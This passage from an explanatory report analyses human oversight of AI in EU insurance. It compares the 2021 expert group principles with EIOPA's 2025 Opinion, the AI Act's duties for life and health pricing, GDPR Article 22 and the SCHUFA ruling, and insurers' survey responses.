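The case for relying on explainable fraud scores is weaker. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw a LIME-based grade for each of an applicant's characteristics, but the discriminatory AI still influenced them. An explanation is more likely to help if an investigator can verify it. For example, an investigator can check "third claim from this garage in a month", but not "high network risk", which only restates the score.

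The interviewed professionals also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. An insurer could gather evidence for this guidance by having handlers value a sample of claims before seeing the AI's estimate, then comparing both figures with the final repair bill.

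## How much of the principle do supervisors and the law now expect?

For most uses of AI in insurance, supervisors now expect the organisational part of the principle: a board that is accountable for AI, written roles, effective controls and trained staff. The law goes further in two cases. From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require insurers that use AI to price life and health insurance to assign oversight of it to competent people with real authority. The GDPR, which predates the 2021 report, lets consumers demand that a person review some automated decisions.

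### From advice to supervision

The 2021 report was not binding, and commentators differed on what would follow. Dambly and Beelen (2021), in *Analysis of the "Artificial Intelligence governance principles"*, called it the first EU regulation of AI in insurance, but also said that the expert group's views were "purely advisory". They had no doubt that EIOPA would soon approve the report more formally, and urged insurers to start applying it. CMS Law-Now (2021), a law firm's news service, said only that the principles indicated how the insurance market would change.

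The law firm was right to be more cautious, because EIOPA did not adopt the report. Four years later, in August 2025, it published its own Opinion instead. The Opinion drew on the report and included three of its tools in an annex as illustrations (the indicators for impact assessment, the list of records for higher-risk systems and the fairness metrics). EIOPA left out the group's table of who approves an AI system.

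EIOPA addressed the Opinion to national supervisors. For an Irish insurer, that means the Central Bank of Ireland, as William Fry's *Integrating AI Systems* explains. A supervisor that doesn't intend to follow EIOPA's guidelines must say so and give reasons, but this duty doesn't apply to opinions. Even so, *Understanding the Implications of Europe's Latest AI Regulatory Guidance for Credit Insurance*, from ICISA, a trade association of credit and surety insurers, advised companies to read the Opinion carefully because it is likely to affect what supervisors expect of them.

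According to EIOPA (2025), the Opinion sets no new requirements and only clarifies how existing insurance law applies to AI. If a supervisor found that an insurer had documented no responsibilities for its motor pricing model, the supervisor would have to base any action on Solvency II, but could use the Opinion to show how Solvency II applies to such a model.

From August 2027, two years after publication, EIOPA will look at how national supervisors have dealt with AI and whether their practices have converged. Supervisors could pass this review by all asking insurers for the same policy documents. EIOPA has not said that it will test whether oversight inside insurers catches errors.

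### What EIOPA kept, sharpened and dropped

The Opinion covers human oversight in about a page, compared with eight in the 2021 report.

| Subject | Expert group, 2021 | EIOPA, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Management board | Bears ultimate responsibility, has sufficient understanding, gets regular updates | Is responsible for overall use, has sufficient knowledge, sets and communicates policy |
| Compliance | Follows changes in the law and monitors the catalogue of AI tools | Verifies that AI use is lawful |
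| Internal audit | Examines the algorithms and their governance | Verifies that AI use is lawful |
| Risk management | Reviews whether existing controls still work | Does not appear in the list of roles |
| Actuarial function | Its holder understands AI well enough to challenge it | Is responsible for controls on AI within its remit |
| Data protection officer | Joins at the outset | Verifies that the use of personal data is lawful |
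| Developers and end users | Have their own entries | Count only as "relevant staff" |
| AI officer or committee | Optional | Optional |
| Training | Adequate for each role | Sufficient to make oversight effective |
| Effects on jobs | Firms assess them and inform staff | Firms may hold a dialogue with social partners |
| Life cycle | Human involvement throughout | Effective internal controls throughout |

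The most important change is in the last row. The expert group defined oversight as direct human involvement, however slight. EIOPA gave no definition and expects insurers to have effective internal controls, which can be fully automatic. The group's guardrails held back a decision until a member of staff had checked it, while EIOPA's should keep a system working as intended and respecting customers' rights, with or without a person. However, EIOPA's controls have to be effective, a standard that the group set for oversight of fraud detection but not in its general definition. An insurer could meet the group's definition by having an analyst clean the training data, but that wouldn't show a supervisor that its controls work.

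EIOPA was stricter than the group in some other respects. Insurers should include escalation procedures in their policy documents, and the actuarial function has to answer for controls as well as understand the techniques. The group let firms compensate for an unexplainable model with more human oversight if there was no alternative, or if the economic benefits clearly outweighed the risks. EIOPA allowed this only if there was no alternative, and gave software that processes images, video or text as an example. An insurer that could price motor policies with an explainable model would therefore struggle to justify an opaque one just because it was more profitable.

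The biggest loss is the group's 2021 demand that firms assess how AI affects their employees' work and tell them about it. Firms can now choose whether to discuss the subject with unions. EIOPA also left out the group's examples of when a person should check a claim and no longer describes the duties of the people who build and use AI systems.

Oddly, EIOPA's list of roles gives compliance and audit the same task and doesn't mention the risk management function, even though EIOPA wants insurers to manage AI within their risk management systems. An insurer that followed the list literally would have two functions checking compliance with the law and nobody independent checking the model, though Solvency II still requires auditors to assess internal controls. EIOPA allows insurers to outsource some oversight functions if the entities involved are independent of each other and the insurer remains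 responsible. This could help a small company that has nobody able to test a machine-learning model.

The legal basis for intermediaries is somewhat firmer than in 2021, because EIOPA relied on the Insurance Distribution Directive, which covers brokers, and not only on Solvency II. But of the three provisions it cited for human oversight, two apply only to insurers and the third to companies that design insurance products. The legal basis for human oversight therefore remains weak for a broker that only sells other companies' policies.

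### Life and health insurance under the AI Act

The Opinion doesn't cover AI practices that the AI Act prohibits or systems that it classes as high-risk. When EIOPA's expert group finished its report, the European Commission's proposal for the Act was two months old and didn't list insurance among the high-risk uses. The final Act of 2024 lists risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It doesn't list motor insurance, home insurance or claims handling, even in health insurance. A health insurer may therefore have to follow the Act for the model that sets premiums and the Opinion for the model that assesses bills.

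The Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that only do preparatory work. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so few models that assess an individual's health or life expectancy are likely to qualify.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The provider has to help them stay aware of automation bias. This awareness may not help much, since the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment picked up some of the AI's bias despite a warning.

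Article 26 covers the deployer, the company that uses the system. As a deployer, an insurer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most, because even a well-trained underwriter can't oversee a model without being allowed to overrule it. The insurer must also monitor the system and tell applicants that it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. If it has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. The expert group had left open who should suspend a system, and the Act at least makes this the insurer's duty.

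Many insurers will have both sets of duties. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) reports that insurers develop most of their AI systems in-house, and under the Act a company that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. Life and health insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system, and describe their human oversight in that assessment. The Act avoids some duplication by treating a financial institution as meeting its duty to monitor the system if it follows the governance rules of its own sector, which for insurers come from Solvency II.

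None of this requires a person to approve each premium. A life insurer can still issue quotes automatically if the people overseeing the model can follow what it does and intervene.

The Act addresses some of the expert group's concern for employees. It also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, and employers must inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI at work. An insurer that uses AI to score its own sales staff will therefore be legally required to tell them, whereas the Opinion only suggests a dialogue.

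These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses described here. Until then, the models that lawmakers considered the riskiest in insurance fall outside both the Opinion and the stricter rules. Solvency II still covers these models, and a supervisor could reasonably expect at least as much oversight for them as for a motor pricing model. The 2024 text also exempts systems already in use when the rules start until their design changes significantly, which gives insurers a reason to launch new models early.

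The rules on staff knowledge are separate and began earlier. As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the AI Act required all providers and deployers, whatever the risk level of their systems, to take measures to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this requirement with one for itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy. Older guidance on Article 4 may therefore be out of date, and insurers may want to check the wording in the amended Act.

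### When a score is already a decision

The Opinion expects insurers to offer redress, for which their ordinary complaints procedures would normally suffice, and to explain on request how AI influenced a decision that materially affects the customer. It gives customers no right to a human reviewer. A consumer who wants anything more has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law allows it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. For decisions based on health data, the company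 generally needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

National laws can make exceptions for insurance. German data protection law, for example, allows an insurer to decide a claim automatically if the claimant gets everything they asked for.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice interpreted the word "solely" in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which calculated the score automatically from personal data. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, there would be a gap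 in protection, because SCHUFA could avoid explaining the score and the lender usually couldn't explain it.

The ruling concerned credit, but the reasoning carries over to insurance. Suppose an outside company scores motor claims for signs of fraud, and a handler rejects nearly every claim with a high score. The score then probably counts as the decision, and the company that calculates it has to comply with Article 22. If the insurer calculates the score itself, the issue is whether the handler plays a genuine part in the decision. EU data protection authorities have said in guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A handler who investigates each flagged claim and often pays it would meet that standard.

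Article 22 of the GDPR partly conflicts with the expert group's view that staff shouldn't decide individual premiums. If an automatic quote has a significant enough effect on a customer, the customer can demand that a person review it. Insurers can follow both if the employee checks the data and the reasoning but doesn't change the tariff. It is less clear which decisions have a significant enough effect. Refusing health cover almost certainly does, while adding €15 to the price of a travel policy almost certainly doesn't.

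In November 2025 the Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The change would make it easier for insurers to automate underwriting, but customers could still demand human intervention afterwards.

### Traditional models and new burdens

The Actuarial Association of Europe, whose member associations represent nearly 30,000 actuaries, supported EIOPA's flexible approach. Its main objection concerned the boundary between AI and older methods. Insurers have long set premiums with generalised linear models (GLMs), formulas that combine the effects of rating factors such as a driver's age or the type of car. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2025) argued that GLMs should not carry the same governance burden as AI. In its full response, *EIOPA Consultation* (2025), it asked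 for a clearer boundary between the two.

In its final Opinion, EIOPA adopted the AI Act's definition of an AI system and quoted Commission guidelines that exclude some systems built on well-established methods, including linear and logistic regression. This suggests that ordinary generalised linear models (GLMs) are excluded, though EIOPA didn't say so outright and left further clarification to the Commission's AI Office. EIOPA added that insurance law requires adequate and proportionate governance for mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

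An actuary can read a small GLM line by line, so proportionate governance for it should be light whether or not it meets the definition of AI. But EIOPA's expert group pointed out that complex GLMs can also be black boxes. A GLM with hundreds of interacting factors may need more human scrutiny than a small decision tree that counts as AI. The actuaries are right that the burden should differ between models, but it should depend on how hard a model is to check and how much harm it could do.

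Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, objected more broadly that insurers already had governance systems, and it questioned EIOPA's claim that the draft introduced no new requirements. This objection is weak for human oversight, since Solvency II already demanded clear responsibilities and internal controls, but it is stronger elsewhere. For instance, EIOPA based the expectation that insurers explain AI's influence on a decision partly on a rule about product information for customers, which is a strained reading of that rule.

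Consumers have more reason to complain that EIOPA asked for too little. BETTER FINANCE hoped in 2021 that the report would lead to industry standards and regulation. Outside life and health insurance, it has led to general guidance for supervisors. EIOPA considered writing detailed guidance for particular uses of AI and recognised in its impact assessment that this would largely remove the risks to customers from those uses. It also recognised that general guidance might let systems onto the market without sufficient safeguards. It chose general guidance because laws already existed, uses differ, and detailed guidance would be costly and would have to be issued one use at a time. Those are fair reasons for not covering every use at once, but they don't explain why EIOPA couldn't have started with one common and consequential decision, such as refusing a claim.

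### What insurers report

According to EIOPA's 2024 report on digitalisation, which the impact assessment summarises, 50% of responding insurers used AI in non-life insurance, and another 30% expected to do so within three years. In life insurance, 24% used it and another 39% expected to within the same period. Insurers mostly used simpler, more explainable algorithms, usually with human oversight, though some systems were highly automated.

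The results of the 2026 survey on generative AI were similar. Participating insurers account for an estimated 80% of EU premiums, according to the consultancy iason (2026). DLA Piper reports that 65% already used generative AI and 23% planned to within three years. Internal tasks such as extracting data from documents made up 64% of the uses, and customer-facing applications 36%. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) reports that most insurers were still at the proof-of-concept stage. In a statement published with the results, EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, welcomed insurers' gradual expansion of their use of the technology "with strong human oversight" (EIOPA, 2026).

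These findings are encouraging but limited. Oversight is easy while a tool is on trial and an employee reads every summary it writes. Once the tool answers thousands of customers a day, oversight becomes expensive and the insurer has most reason to cut it back. The surveys also rely on insurers' own descriptions, and "human oversight" can mean anything from approving each payment to reading a monthly report. A more informative survey would ask how many outputs staff check and how many they change.

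AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves, will make this harder. Mitton and Smith include automation levels and "agentic" AI among the survey's topics. The Opinion has no separate guidance on agents, but under two of its provisions insurers should consider how autonomously a system can act when they assess its impact, and should test its possible connections to other AI systems. An agent might read a claim, order an inspection and send the claimant an offer. A handler who sees only the offer may not know that the agent ordered the wrong inspection, so before using the agent, the insurer has to decide which steps need approval. EIOPA plans more detailed work on specific AI systems, where it could usefully address this choice.
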